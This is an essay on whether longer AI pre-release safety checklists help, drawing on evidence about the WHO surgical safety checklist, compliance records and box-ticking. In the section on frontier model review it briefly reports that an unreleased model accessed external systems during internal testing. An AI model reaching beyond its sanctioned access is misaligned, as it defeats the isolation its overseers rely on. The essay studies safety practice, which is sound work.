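# When longer safety checklists stop making AI deployment safer

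## Checklists, alarms and AI deployment reviews

Companies that build the most capable AI models review each model before release. Reviewers test what the model can do, answer set questions about its risks and confirm that its safeguards work. Hospitals have a similar but much older practice, in which surgical teams stop at fixed moments in an operation to go through a short list of safety checks. Researchers have had well over a decade to measure how those lists affect patients.

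Suppose a review team has 80 working hours to check 40 items before a launch, and management adds 20 more items without moving the date. If the team divides its time evenly, each item now gets an hour and 20 minutes instead of two hours. The release becomes safer if a new item exposes a danger that the original 40 would have missed and someone acts on it. But if a reviewer would have used the lost 40 minutes to notice that an important test had gone wrong, the longer checklist makes the release less safe. The added items may also have no effect on safety.

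### The WHO Surgical Safety Checklist

A checklist is a list of actions or facts, called items, that people confirm at a set moment, acknowledging each confirmation. The World Health Organization (WHO) published its one-page Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. By 2015, operating rooms in more than 4,130 hospitals across 122 countries had to use it (Gillespie and Marshall, *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery*, 2015). The checklist has three pause points, called Sign In, Time Out and Sign Out, when work stops until somebody has confirmed the listed items.

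Before anaesthesia, the patient confirms their identity, the operation, its site on the body and their consent. The team confirms that the surgeon has marked the site, that the anaesthetist has checked the machine and the drugs, and that a pulse oximeter (a blood-oxygen sensor) is on the patient and working. The anaesthetist then answers questions about allergies, a difficult airway and the risk of losing more than half a litre of blood.

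Before the surgeon makes the incision, everyone in the room gives their name and role and confirms the patient's identity, the procedure and the incision site. They check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the scans the surgeon needs are on display. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each tell the others what worries them about the case. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms which operation the team performed, accounts for the instruments, sponges and needles, and reads the specimen labels aloud. The team notes any faulty equipment and discusses the patient's recovery.

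WHO's manual for hospitals (2009) put one person, often a nurse, in charge of the checklist. This coordinator asks for each confirmation aloud and should hold the team at the pause point until it has dealt with every item. WHO conceded that this may irritate colleagues. If there is no working oximeter, the surgeon and anaesthetist should consider postponing the operation, unless the delay would cause the patient to die or lose a limb.

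WHO deliberately left most surgical steps off its surgical safety checklist. In *Perspectives in quality*, Weiser, Haynes and colleagues (2010), who helped design the checklist, explain that the designers wanted only "killer items", steps that teams often overlook and that put the patient in the greatest danger when missed. They aimed for a list that a team could usually finish in 60 to 90 seconds. Because hospitals rarely recognise or publicise their errors, the designers relied on expert consensus about where those errors occur.

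Such a list could prevent harm in two main ways. The first is by catching omissions. Weiser and colleagues took the idea of "error trapping" from aviation, where crews assume that people will forget steps and look for the forgotten ones while they can still put them right. A surgical team that discovers before the incision that nobody gave the antibiotic can still give it. The second is by making people talk. Gillespie and Marshall describe the list's purpose as a dialogue that flattens the surgical team's hierarchy, in which a junior nurse might otherwise keep quiet about a surgeon's mistake. This is why the list includes introductions. WHO's *Patient safety* (2014), which answers hospitals' questions, mentions evidence that a person who has spoken aloud once is more likely to speak up later.

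WHO did not choose between these explanations, and it added others, such as the pauses themselves and the wider use of equipment. Which explanation is right affects how long a checklist should be. An extra item can help if the list works by catching omissions and people do forget that step. But if the list works by getting the team to talk, an extra item may do harm, because the team will rush the conversation to finish the list.

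Sources differ on how many items the WHO surgical safety checklist has, though the form is essentially the same in each case. WHO (2009) lists 19. Tan, Ngwayi and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist*, count 22, and *World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist Modification* (2020) gives 28. The gap between 19 and 22 disappears if the surgeon's three questions before the incision (critical steps, duration, expected blood loss) count as one item and the nurses' two questions as another. China's health ministry has a version with 33 items, partly because it split the opening question about identity, site, procedure and consent into four. It also dropped five of WHO's items and added several of its own. A higher count can therefore mean more checks or the same checks split into more items.

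### Alarms, questionnaires, risk assessments and safety cases

An alarm is a signal that a device or program gives when a reading or event meets a preset condition. It interrupts whoever is working at a time nobody chose, whereas a team decides when to run a checklist. At the pause point, for example, a surgical team confirms that the pulse oximeter's sensor works. An hour into the operation, a change in the oximeter's sound pulls the anaesthetist away from another task.

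People answer a questionnaire in prose, which someone else has to read and judge. A risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Real documents mix these forms. The WHO list includes an open question about recovery, and its item on blood loss makes sense only if somebody has already estimated the risk. AI reviews mix them far more, which affects how long an extra item takes. A surgical team can confirm in seconds that a colleague has done some piece of work, but an item in an AI review often requires the team to do the work itself. To assess whether its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model could help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate the work of acquiring pathogens, and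 scored it on a biology benchmark, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Twenty more items like Anthropic's could take months, compared with a few minutes for twenty more surgical ones.

### How a developer reviews a frontier model

Developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, usually work from a frontier safety framework. This is a published policy for testing such models for severe risks and deciding which safeguards they need. A severe risk is a risk of mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control over AI systems. Exact definitions vary, even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act, notes that the company's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk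 differently.

Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve. Typically, a company first works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone attack critical infrastructure. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger would require stronger protection. Evaluators, the people inside or outside the company who judge the evidence, test whether the model has reached that threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards, such as limits on what users can get the model to do, or tighter security around its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions under which the company would halt a deployment.

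On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached such a threshold, the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company's rules required stronger safeguards.

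Someone must then approve the deployment. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The developer publishes the model with a system card, a document that describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

But release is a late pause point. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began rewriting its framework. No release checklist of any length could have prevented that incident, because it happened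 before release. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

### Items listed, recorded and done, and harm prevented

People draw the wrong conclusions about long checklists when they treat four quantities as one: the number of items on the list, the number marked complete, the number actually done, and the amount of harm the work prevented.

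A checklist item can have high recorded compliance, the share of cases in which the form shows the check as complete, but low adherence, the share of cases in which somebody performed the action. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* (Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods, 2013) reports observations from operating rooms in two British hospitals and one in sub-Saharan Africa, all of which had adopted a version of WHO's list. The African hospital had no surgical markers, but the answer to "is the site marked?" on its forms was always "yes". Recorded compliance for that item was therefore 100%, while adherence was presumably close to zero.

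If the hospital bought markers and every surgeon used them, the forms would look exactly as they did before. Adherence would rise to 100%, but this would prevent additional harm only in the few operations where the team would otherwise have cut in the wrong place. An anaesthetist in one of the British hospitals similarly told the researchers that staff do most of the listed things anyway, and that the list is for the rare day when somebody forgets to check which leg to operate on. Aveling and colleagues collected evidence about forms and behaviour but had no data on outcomes such as deaths, so their study can't establish how often that day comes.

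An AI review can have the same gaps. Evaluators may put too little effort into a test to show what the model can do, and a reader of the system card may see only that the test was completed. METR found a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in seven of the twelve policies. Even a well-run test prevents no harm if no result would have changed the decision to release the model.

### Where the comparison with surgery is weak

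Operations and complications are common enough that researchers can introduce a surgical checklist and count complications and deaths over some months. WHO cites an estimate of 234 million operations a year and says more than 7 million patients have complications, of whom a million die. Its pilot study covered more than 7,600 patients in eight hospitals within a year. A large AI developer releases a few frontier models in that time, and the harms that matter most are rare. If a company had made ten releases without a catastrophe, and each carried the same independent risk, that risk could still be as high as about 26% per release, at the usual 95% confidence level. The company could not tell from outcomes alone whether twenty extra checklist items had helped.

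AI models also change from one review to the next. A test that was informative about last year's model may reveal little about its successor, which may have abilities that nobody thought to test, whereas evidence that antibiotics before an incision prevent infection will still hold for next year's patients. OpenAI describes a similar difficulty with safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. The company treats them as something to build towards because new complexity emerges at each level of capability and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

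Surgery's borrowing from aviation was also imperfect. Weiser and colleagues pointed out that operating rooms vary far more than cockpits, that pilots share the fate of their passengers, and that surgeons resist standard procedures that pilots accept. Pilots also hold a briefing before every flight, but surgical teams had no such habit, so the designers had to write the briefing into the checklist. They kept aviation's method and wrote new content, which seems the right way to apply medicine's lessons to AI. Reviewers at an AI company, like surgical teams, have limited time and must confirm things to one another. Hospital studies are therefore useful evidence about how reviewers may behave when a list grows, but they don't show which tests would expose a dangerous model.

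## What surgical checklists did to deaths and complications

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) gave the first evidence that WHO's checklist greatly reduced surgical deaths and complications. They ran WHO's pilot study in eight hospitals, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards, until the patient went home or 30 days had passed. The rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

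### What the pilot study could show

In the pilot, researchers measured outcomes before and after introducing the checklist. The fall in complications was much too large to be luck, but the study can't show what would have happened without the checklist, because nobody followed similar patients who went without it over the same months. Surgery might have been getting safer anyway, or the second group of patients might have been healthier. Staff may also work more carefully when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect).

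Haynes and colleagues answered some of these objections. They finished the study within a year, which left little time for surgical care to improve generally, and the mix of patients barely changed. The result also held whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, although staff would have known about the project either way.

Other changes made along with the checklist are harder to rule out as causes. The researchers first told each hospital's local leader where its care was deficient. Staff then got lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the researchers sent a training video and visited every site. Three hospitals changed where they gave antibiotics, because patients who were supposed to get them on the ward often got them late. The pilot therefore tested a whole programme, of which the checklist was the main part.

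Results from individual hospitals fit both of the explanations that WHO left open, catching omissions and getting people to talk. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as expected if the checklist caught omissions. At one hospital in a rich country, 94% of patients were already getting all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked. That figure did not change, but complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better conversation could explain the fall, and so could the Hawthorne effect or chance.

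The halving of deaths came mainly from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in richer countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, or from fewer than 20 deaths to about a dozen, which could easily be chance. Health services in rich countries nevertheless acted quickly, with Britain's National Health Service starting a nationwide programme within weeks of the study's publication.

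### Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used this change as a natural experiment in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared two three-month periods at each hospital, one ending three months before it adopted its checklist and the other starting three months after. Their data covered 101 hospitals, with 109,341 operations in the first period and 106,370 in the second.

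After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients and their operations, the share of patients who died in hospital or within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the share with complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. No hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, which might happen by chance among a hundred hospitals. Unplanned returns to the operating room fell slightly, but recorded blood clots in deep veins rose.

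The odds ratio for death, which divides the odds of dying after the change by the odds before it, was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). When deaths are this rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the risks, so the best estimate is about 9% fewer deaths, and the data are compatible with anything from 20% fewer to 3% more. If the checklist had halved deaths in Ontario, the ratio would have been near 0.5, far outside the confidence interval. The result therefore rules out an effect there as large as the pilot's. It does not rule out a reduction of a tenth, which most patients would think well worth a minute of the surgeon's time and which would mean about 75 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations.

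The corresponding ratio for complications was 0.97, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.03, so even a modest benefit looks doubtful. This ratio is less reliable than the one for deaths because Urbach and colleagues took complications from administrative records, which omit some that a researcher would find in the patient's chart.

In the first half of 2013, almost all of Ontario's 97 large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, and the lowest figure was 91.6%. The hospitals supplied these figures themselves, and Urbach and colleagues accepted that poor adherence might explain their result.

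A second Ontario study, *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario* (O’Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, 2016), compared children's surgery in a year before the reporting rule with a year after it, covering 28,772 operations in 116 hospitals. Complications affected 4.08% of children before and 4.12% after, an odds ratio of 1.01 with an interval from 0.90 to 1.14. Only one child died, too few to measure any effect on deaths. The study may also understate any benefit, because some Ontario hospitals had adopted a checklist as early as 2008 and could have been using it during the "before" year.

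### The Norwegian trial

A randomised trial can separate a checklist's effect from a general improvement in surgery, but it is awkward to arrange because a surgical team can't use the list for one patient and forget about it for the next. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), got round this with a stepped-wedge design. They drew lots for the order in which five surgical specialties, at two Norwegian hospitals, would start using a 20-item version of WHO's list. After three months of ordinary care, a new specialty started every three to four weeks, so some had the checklist while others were still waiting for it.

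Complications followed 19.9% of the 2,212 operations without the checklist and 11.5% of those with it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Nearly all of it came from the smaller hospital, where the death rate fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. At the larger hospital, it fell from 1.4% to 1.3%.

In a 2019 exchange in the medical journal BMJ, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Urbach and Justin Dimick, a surgeon at the University of Michigan, objected that the trial's analysis had excluded patients whose teams did not follow the checklist. The 11.5% does cover only the 2,263 operations in which the team used all three parts of the checklist, leaving out another 820 in which the team used some of it or none. If teams tend to skip the checklist when a patient is in serious trouble, this exclusion makes it look better than it is.

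In the online responses collected in The BMJ's *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), Haugen and colleagues replied that their paper had also given the complication rate for all 3,083 operations after the rollout, which was 12.4%. The exclusion therefore accounts for less than one percentage point of the fall in complications, and the critics were wrong to suggest that it mattered much to that result. The Haugen paper gives no such figure for deaths.

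A more serious problem is that the mix of operations changed. Orthopaedic surgery made up 33% of operations without the checklist and 55% of those with it, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. After adjusting for specialty, age, illness and other differences, Haugen and colleagues still found almost twice the odds of a complication without the checklist (odds ratio 1.95, interval 1.59 to 2.40). But they ran this adjustment only on the operations with a complete checklist, so it doesn't deal with both problems at once. The true uncertainty is probably wider than their interval, because the random draw involved just five specialties and the researchers did not calculate how similar patients within a specialty were.

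Urbach and Dimick also criticized the lack of blinding. The Norwegians replied that teams can't be blinded to a checklist they read aloud. The operating teams did not know which outcomes the researchers would count, and the staff who cared for patients afterwards did not know who had been in which group. To explain the result, the Norwegians pointed to a later analysis in which they found that teams with the checklist used warmed fluids and warming blankets more and timed antibiotics better. These changes were associated with better outcomes. In a separate study at the time of the rollout, they did not find the improvement in safety culture they had expected. In Norway, at least, the checklist seems to have worked mainly by getting staff to carry out specific steps.

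### Other randomised trials

Boyd, Wu and Stelfox (2017), in *The Impact of Checklists on Inpatient Safety Outcomes*, searched for every randomised trial of a checklist for hospital patients and found nine, with 16,987 patients in total. The checklists had 2 to 54 items and covered matters as different as pain control and the handover of patients between doctors. Three trials reported deaths within 30 days. Pooling them gave an odds ratio of 0.60 (interval 0.41 to 0.89), which looks like strong evidence that checklists save lives.

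The evidence from the three trials is much weaker than it looks. Together they recorded roughly 110 deaths, about half of them in one Indian hospital. Chaudhary and colleagues randomly assigned 700 surgical patients there, and 5.7% died with a modified WHO checklist, compared with 10.0% without it. This was the only one of the three trials to find a significant difference. The other two were the Norwegian trial and a trial of a checklist for sending heart-failure patients home, in which about five of 96 people died.

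The Indian trial compared a modified WHO checklist of 24 items with the hospital's existing nine-item list, which covered identity, consent, the surgical site and the instrument count. Patients did better with the longer list, but the two lists also differed in content, and one hospital's result can't show whether the number of items made the difference.

A far larger trial, in 118 Brazilian intensive-care units, found no effect on deaths. About 2,300 of its 6,761 patients died. Half the units added an 11-item checklist to their daily rounds, set goals for each patient and prompted doctors to follow them up, while the other half carried on as usual. Boyd and colleagues report that 32.9% of patients died in the checklist units and 34.8% in the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.02 (interval 0.82 to 1.26). Boyd and colleagues left the trial out of the pooled estimate, which covered only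 deaths within 30 days, whereas the Brazilian researchers counted deaths in hospital for up to 60 days.

The Brazilian checklist changed how staff treated patients. Fewer patients had urinary catheters (62.8% against 74.8%), and more of those on ventilators got the gentler breaths that the list recommended. But infections did not fall, and better adherence did not measurably improve outcomes, perhaps because many patients were so ill that other factors decided whether they lived. Intensive care is also very different from surgery, and daily rounds have no single moment like the one before an incision.

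### Scotland and South Carolina

The Scottish Patient Safety Programme introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 and backed it with years of support. In *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland* (2019), Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues analysed every admission to the country's acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014. They used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a change and tests whether that trend shifts when the change arrives. This is much better than comparing two periods because it accounts for surgery that was already getting safer.

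Deaths after surgery in Scotland fell faster once hospitals began introducing the checklist. According to HealthDay (2019), the death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the rollout, 0.069 points a year during it and 0.019 points a year afterwards. MDDUS's *Post-surgical deaths in Scotland fall by a third* (2019) reports an overall fall of 36.6%, to 0.46 deaths per 100 operations. Patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is an unlikely explanation.

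Better surgical care is a likely explanation for the fall in deaths, but the checklist was only part of that care. Jason Leitch, Scotland's national clinical director, who co-wrote the study, told Medical Xpress (2019) that the checklist had played a key role but that the programme had also introduced other surgical safety measures. A comparison with non-surgical patients can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of those measures.

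South Carolina's hospitals could choose to join a statewide programme that offered coaching, team training and support from other hospitals. In the BMJ exchange, Haynes and Gawande report that deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed the programme, with no such change in the rest. Atul Gawande, a surgeon, led the checklist's introduction, and both men co-wrote the Scottish study. They add that deaths fell most where teamwork had improved most, which suggests that conversation mattered more here than it seems to have in Norway. Urbach and Dimick say the same programme had no effect on mortality across the state.

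Both descriptions can be true. But a hospital that completes a long voluntary programme probably has better managers and more motivated surgeons than one that never joins or drops out, so its death rate might have fallen without the programme.

### The argument in the BMJ

Urbach and Dimick begin by arguing that it would be extraordinary if reading the checklist aloud halved surgical deaths, since most of its steps were already compulsory in modern hospitals and nobody has shown that any one of them reduces deaths. Urbach and colleagues had already pointed out in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) that, on earlier estimates, even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery. Stock and Sundt likewise noted, in a commentary summarised in Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015), that memory lapses play a part in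 only a small percentage of significant surgical incidents.

This argument is persuasive for a hospital in Toronto but less so for the poorer hospitals in the pilot study, where staff missed many more steps and a checklist could therefore catch many more omissions. Three of those hospitals had been giving antibiotics properly to fewer than a third of their patients.

Urbach and Dimick then turn to the quality of the evidence, which is mostly before-and-after studies from a period when surgical deaths were falling anyway. They say that the Norwegian study is the only randomised one and that it found no significant fall in deaths. They missed the Indian trial, although its result, from a single hospital, would probably not have changed their minds.

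Urbach and Dimick's main objection is selection bias. They say that studies of whole populations find no effect, while striking effects turn up in selected groups, such as the South Carolina hospitals that completed the programme, or patients whose teams completed every part of the list. This is a good criticism of those studies, but it doesn't apply to the pilot, which enrolled patients consecutively whether or not their teams had used the list well. It also doesn't fit the Scottish study, which they don't mention. That study covered the entire population and found a large fall in deaths.

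Haynes and Gawande reply that the checklist works if hospitals introduce it properly, which takes time and support. They argue that Ontario provided neither. The province made checklists compulsory soon after the pilot, and Urbach and colleagues measured the results only three months after each hospital began using them. Haynes and Gawande also object that the study included many minor outpatient procedures, such as eye operations, in which almost nobody dies.

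The complaint about timing is weak. In the pilot, the researchers began collecting results in the first week of checklist use, so if three months was too soon in Ontario, the pilot should have shown an even smaller effect. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results. The complaint about outpatients is also weak, since Ontario's inpatients had much the same result as everyone else. Their death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a relative drop of about 8% that was not significant.

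Haynes and Gawande have a stronger case on the remaining point, support, because Ontario did not require formal team training. But 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used a special intervention or educational programme, though nobody knows how good these were. If every success is credited to the checklist and every failure is blamed on the way a hospital introduced it, no evidence could count against the checklist. After their study came out, Urbach and colleagues wrote that few of their critics had considered that the checklist itself might not be effective.

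Haynes and Gawande concede a lot at the end. They write that they do not disagree with people who say that nobody can separate the checklist from the training around it, and that studies of checklists may simply pick out the hospitals capable of improving. But they add that even highly motivated teams need tools. Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep using checklists for the sake of teamwork and staff satisfaction. The two sides disagree less about what hospitals should do than about whether to credit the list itself, as Haynes and Gawande do, or everything that good hospitals do when they adopt one.

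### What the checklist does by itself

Later reviews have not settled whether checklists reduce complications and deaths. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) covers 300 studies, only 38% of which described how teams completed the checklist. In those studies, the benefits were clearer for communication and safety culture than for complications and deaths. In July 2026, *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* still linked checklists to fewer complications and deaths, but it is a narrative review and reports an association. Researchers have disputed such associations before. When Abbott and colleagues linked checklist use to lower mortality in an international study, Vargas and Servillo (2018) replied with a letter titled *The World Health Organisation surgical safety checklist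 does not reduce mortality in general surgery*.

Introducing a short surgical checklist, with training and local leadership, probably reduces complications, especially where staff often omit basic steps. It may also prevent some deaths. In well-equipped hospitals that are simply required to use one, it almost certainly doesn't halve deaths, and the reduction may be anywhere from zero to a fifth. There is little sign that a short checklist does harm. Ontario's outpatients had more recorded complications after checklists were introduced, but this was one of many subgroup comparisons, and the study doesn't explain how a checklist could have caused them.

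No study has measured what the checklist achieves without the training and other changes introduced alongside it. The closest evidence comes from Ontario, where hospitals had to report that they used the checklist but did not have to train their teams. The benefit there was too small to detect among more than 200,000 operations. A government that made AI developers complete a release checklist would be in much the same position as Ontario's health ministry. It could require the checklist and publish completion rates, but the pilot's results came from hospitals where researchers had also trained the staff, visited the site and changed how patients got their antibiotics.

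## Why a completed form may not mean a completed check

Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use of the surgical checklist, but their results were disappointing. One explanation is that staff often did not do the checks they recorded. To test this, researchers have to compare recorded compliance with adherence (whether staff did the checks), which they can establish only by watching in person or reviewing a recording. A third measure, completeness, is the share of cases in which every item on the form is marked.

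Most of a hospital's charts can contain a checklist form even when few of the forms are complete. Bekos, Bodner-Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, reviewed 103 gynaecological operations at a university hospital in Vienna where the checklist was compulsory. They found a form in 93% of the charts, but staff had ticked every item in only 22% of cases. Neither figure measures which checks the teams actually did, because the researchers did not watch any operations. Bekos and colleagues accept that teams may have done checks without ticking them, but they considered it "highly unlikely" that staff ticked checks nobody had done.

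### What recordings show

Recordings from other hospitals show that checks are commonly recorded as done when they weren't. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video and audio of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with what nurses had entered in the patients' electronic records. The records showed 89% of the 28 checklist items as done, but the recordings showed only 47%. Nine operations had no Sign Out, yet the records contained one for at least six of them.

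The gap between 89% and 47% exaggerates how much work the teams left out, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage. Staff checked the pulse oximeter and the anaesthetic machine but rarely said so. They also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often before Sign Out. Team introductions are a better test because they can only be done aloud. Nurses marked introductions as done in 43 of the 45 operations, but the recordings contain them in only three.

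Errors also ran the other way. Somebody confirmed the patient's identity in all 45 operations, but the nurse left that item unticked in six.

Sarcevic (2024), in *Analysis of Factors Associated with Clinical Checklist Compliance*, describes a study with a better measure of the work itself. At a children's hospital in Washington, DC, the trauma team's leader ticks items on a tablet while colleagues treat an injured child. Medical experts watched video of 98 cases and noted when the team started and finished each of 32 tasks. The researchers then compared these notes with the tablet's log. Leaders had ticked 91% of the items. Of those ticks, 16% were for tasks the experts judged nobody had done, and another 5% were for tasks the team had started but not finished. Leaders had also failed to tick 134 tasks that the team finished, usually because they hadn't heard a colleague announce the result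 over the noise. After correcting for both kinds of error, the teams completed about 76% of the tasks.

Some of the false ticks were harmless. The eye examination accounted for a fifth of them. Doctors often do it early, while looking at the child's pupils, and the leader ticks it later, when the team reaches that part of the list. The experts followed the guidelines and marked it as not done, because nobody had done it at the listed stage. Kulp, Sarcevic and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Checklist Design Reconsidered*, the published paper on the same 98 cases, that leaders often departed from the guidelines in judging when a task was complete. Other ticks were premature. A leader would tick the item for an intravenous line after seeing a nurse begin to insert it, without waiting to hear that the line was in.

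Written records are a poor substitute for observing the work. *The performance and assessment of hospital trauma teams* (2010) cites evidence that reviewers using medical notes missed 80% of the errors they could find on video.

### Why people tick boxes without checking

Box-ticking means marking items as done without doing the checks. An obvious cause is lack of time. *CORESS Feedback* (Corbett, 2025), a collection of cases from a confidential reporting system for British surgeons, describes a woman who needed a suspected skin cancer removed from her shoulder. The surgeon had expected to spend the day in a clinic and was running late. The hospital had introduced a briefing the week before, after an inspection, and it delayed the start further because staff were not used to it. Somebody had filled in the checklist in advance to "save time", recording the site as marked when it was not, and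 the surgeon removed the wrong lesion. The patient discovered the mistake when her dressing came loose, and the lesion still on her shoulder proved to be cancer.

In that case, a new safety step used up time that the team needed for an old one. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, but a longer list could make an operation more dangerous in this way.

*Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* (Aouicha, Tlili and colleagues, 2026) reports similar pressure on nurses. One nurse said that "we just tick the boxes quickly because the surgeon is impatient". Nurses were expected to start the checklist but had no authority to make a surgeon stop for it, and junior nurses kept quiet when a senior colleague ignored it.

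Staff also tick items without checking them when the check seems pointless. In another of Corbett's cases, a patient's heart stopped four days after a valve operation. The resuscitation trolley should have held leads for an external pacemaker and defibrillator, and somebody had ticked them as present that morning. They were missing, which caused a considerable delay in restoring the patient's circulation. Staff said the daily check was long and complicated, and that it felt unnecessary because there was usually nothing wrong. People have little reason to keep doing a check that almost always passes, and the form looks the same whether they did it or skipped it, so a skipped check can go unnoticed until something is missing.

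Sometimes staff have a good reason to think an item is irrelevant. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* (Bashford, Reshamwalla and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with a plastic surgery team in Addis Ababa that regularly ticked the item for counting swabs and instruments without counting them. Instead, the surgeon looked into the wound and reported that it was clear. Most of the wounds were shallow, and the team counted packs in operations such as palate repair, where one could get lost. This may have been sound judgement, but anyone reading the form would think somebody had counted every time.

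Duplicate checks produce false ticks in a different way. The Washington leaders ticked some tasks that ambulance crews had done before the child arrived, and others, like the eye examination, that a colleague had done as part of something else. In Addis Ababa, the patient confirmed their identity and procedure on arrival, and the team was supposed to confirm both again before the incision. Staff left the second check blank about twice as often as the first. Duplication was probably not the only reason, because staff said the operation might change once the surgeon had seen the wound, and they did not want the form to contradict what they did.

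A check may also take place without the person who most needs to hear it. In Copenhagen, gynaecologists took part in only two of the 45 Sign Ins. Corbett reports on a four-year-old girl who was due to have a hernia at her navel repaired. She was upset, so the trainee surgeon drew a smiley face on her upper abdomen as the site mark. Nobody inspected the mark when she arrived in the operating department, and the team held its Time Out before the trainee had scrubbed in. The trainee then cut at the smiley face. The team had gone through its checklist without anyone comparing the mark with the planned operation.

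Targets could encourage box-ticking by rewarding the form instead of the work, though the evidence for this is indirect. Ontario published its hospitals' figures, which gave the hospitals a reason to report high ones. Colorado hospitals reported that checklists were standard practice, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) found in a statewide survey that staff used them inconsistently. The software in Washington shows the leader every unticked item before the form is submitted and lets the leader tick them on the spot. This is a useful reminder, but ticking the items at that point would also be the easiest way to meet a target for complete forms. None of these studies compares hospitals with and without a target.

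Having no scrutiny did not work well either. Tunisian nurses complained that nobody noticed when a team skipped the checklist, and several asked for regular audits. Ethiopian staff wanted no signature on their form because they feared blame if a patient came to harm. An audit that only counts forms would pressure both groups to produce more of them.

### Do patients do better when the form is complete?

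Even so, two studies found that patients did better when the form was complete. Bekos and colleagues report that in a Dutch study, *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality* (van Klei and colleagues, 2012), the odds ratio for death was 0.44 for completed checklists (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.70), 1.09 for incomplete ones (0.78 to 1.52) and 1.16 for those left blank (0.86 to 1.56). An English study, *Surgical checklist implementation project* (Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues, 2016), found a similar pattern for complications.

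A lower death rate among patients with complete forms could mean that a checklist works only if the team does all of it. It could also appear if the checklist did nothing, because teams are more likely to finish the form when the case is easy. Suppose a hospital does 9,000 planned operations, with a 1% death rate, and 1,000 emergency operations, with a 10% death rate. If teams complete the form in 80% of the planned operations and 20% of the emergencies, the death rate would be 1.2% among patients with complete forms and 3.8% among the rest, even if the form had no effect.

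Real hospitals use checklists less in difficult cases. In the Tunisian hospital, Aouicha and colleagues found a form for 48% of planned operations but only 10% of emergencies. In Washington, leaders left more items unticked when a child had a penetrating injury, such as a stab wound. A death on the operating table can also cause an incomplete form, because the patient may never reach Sign Out. The bias may differ between hospitals. In Vienna, staff completed slightly more of the forms at night, when every operation was unplanned, than during the day.

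Researchers can adjust for urgency, age and illness, but adjusting for the quality of the team is much harder. Teams that finish every item may simply be better teams, just as the South Carolina hospitals that finished their programme may have been better hospitals.

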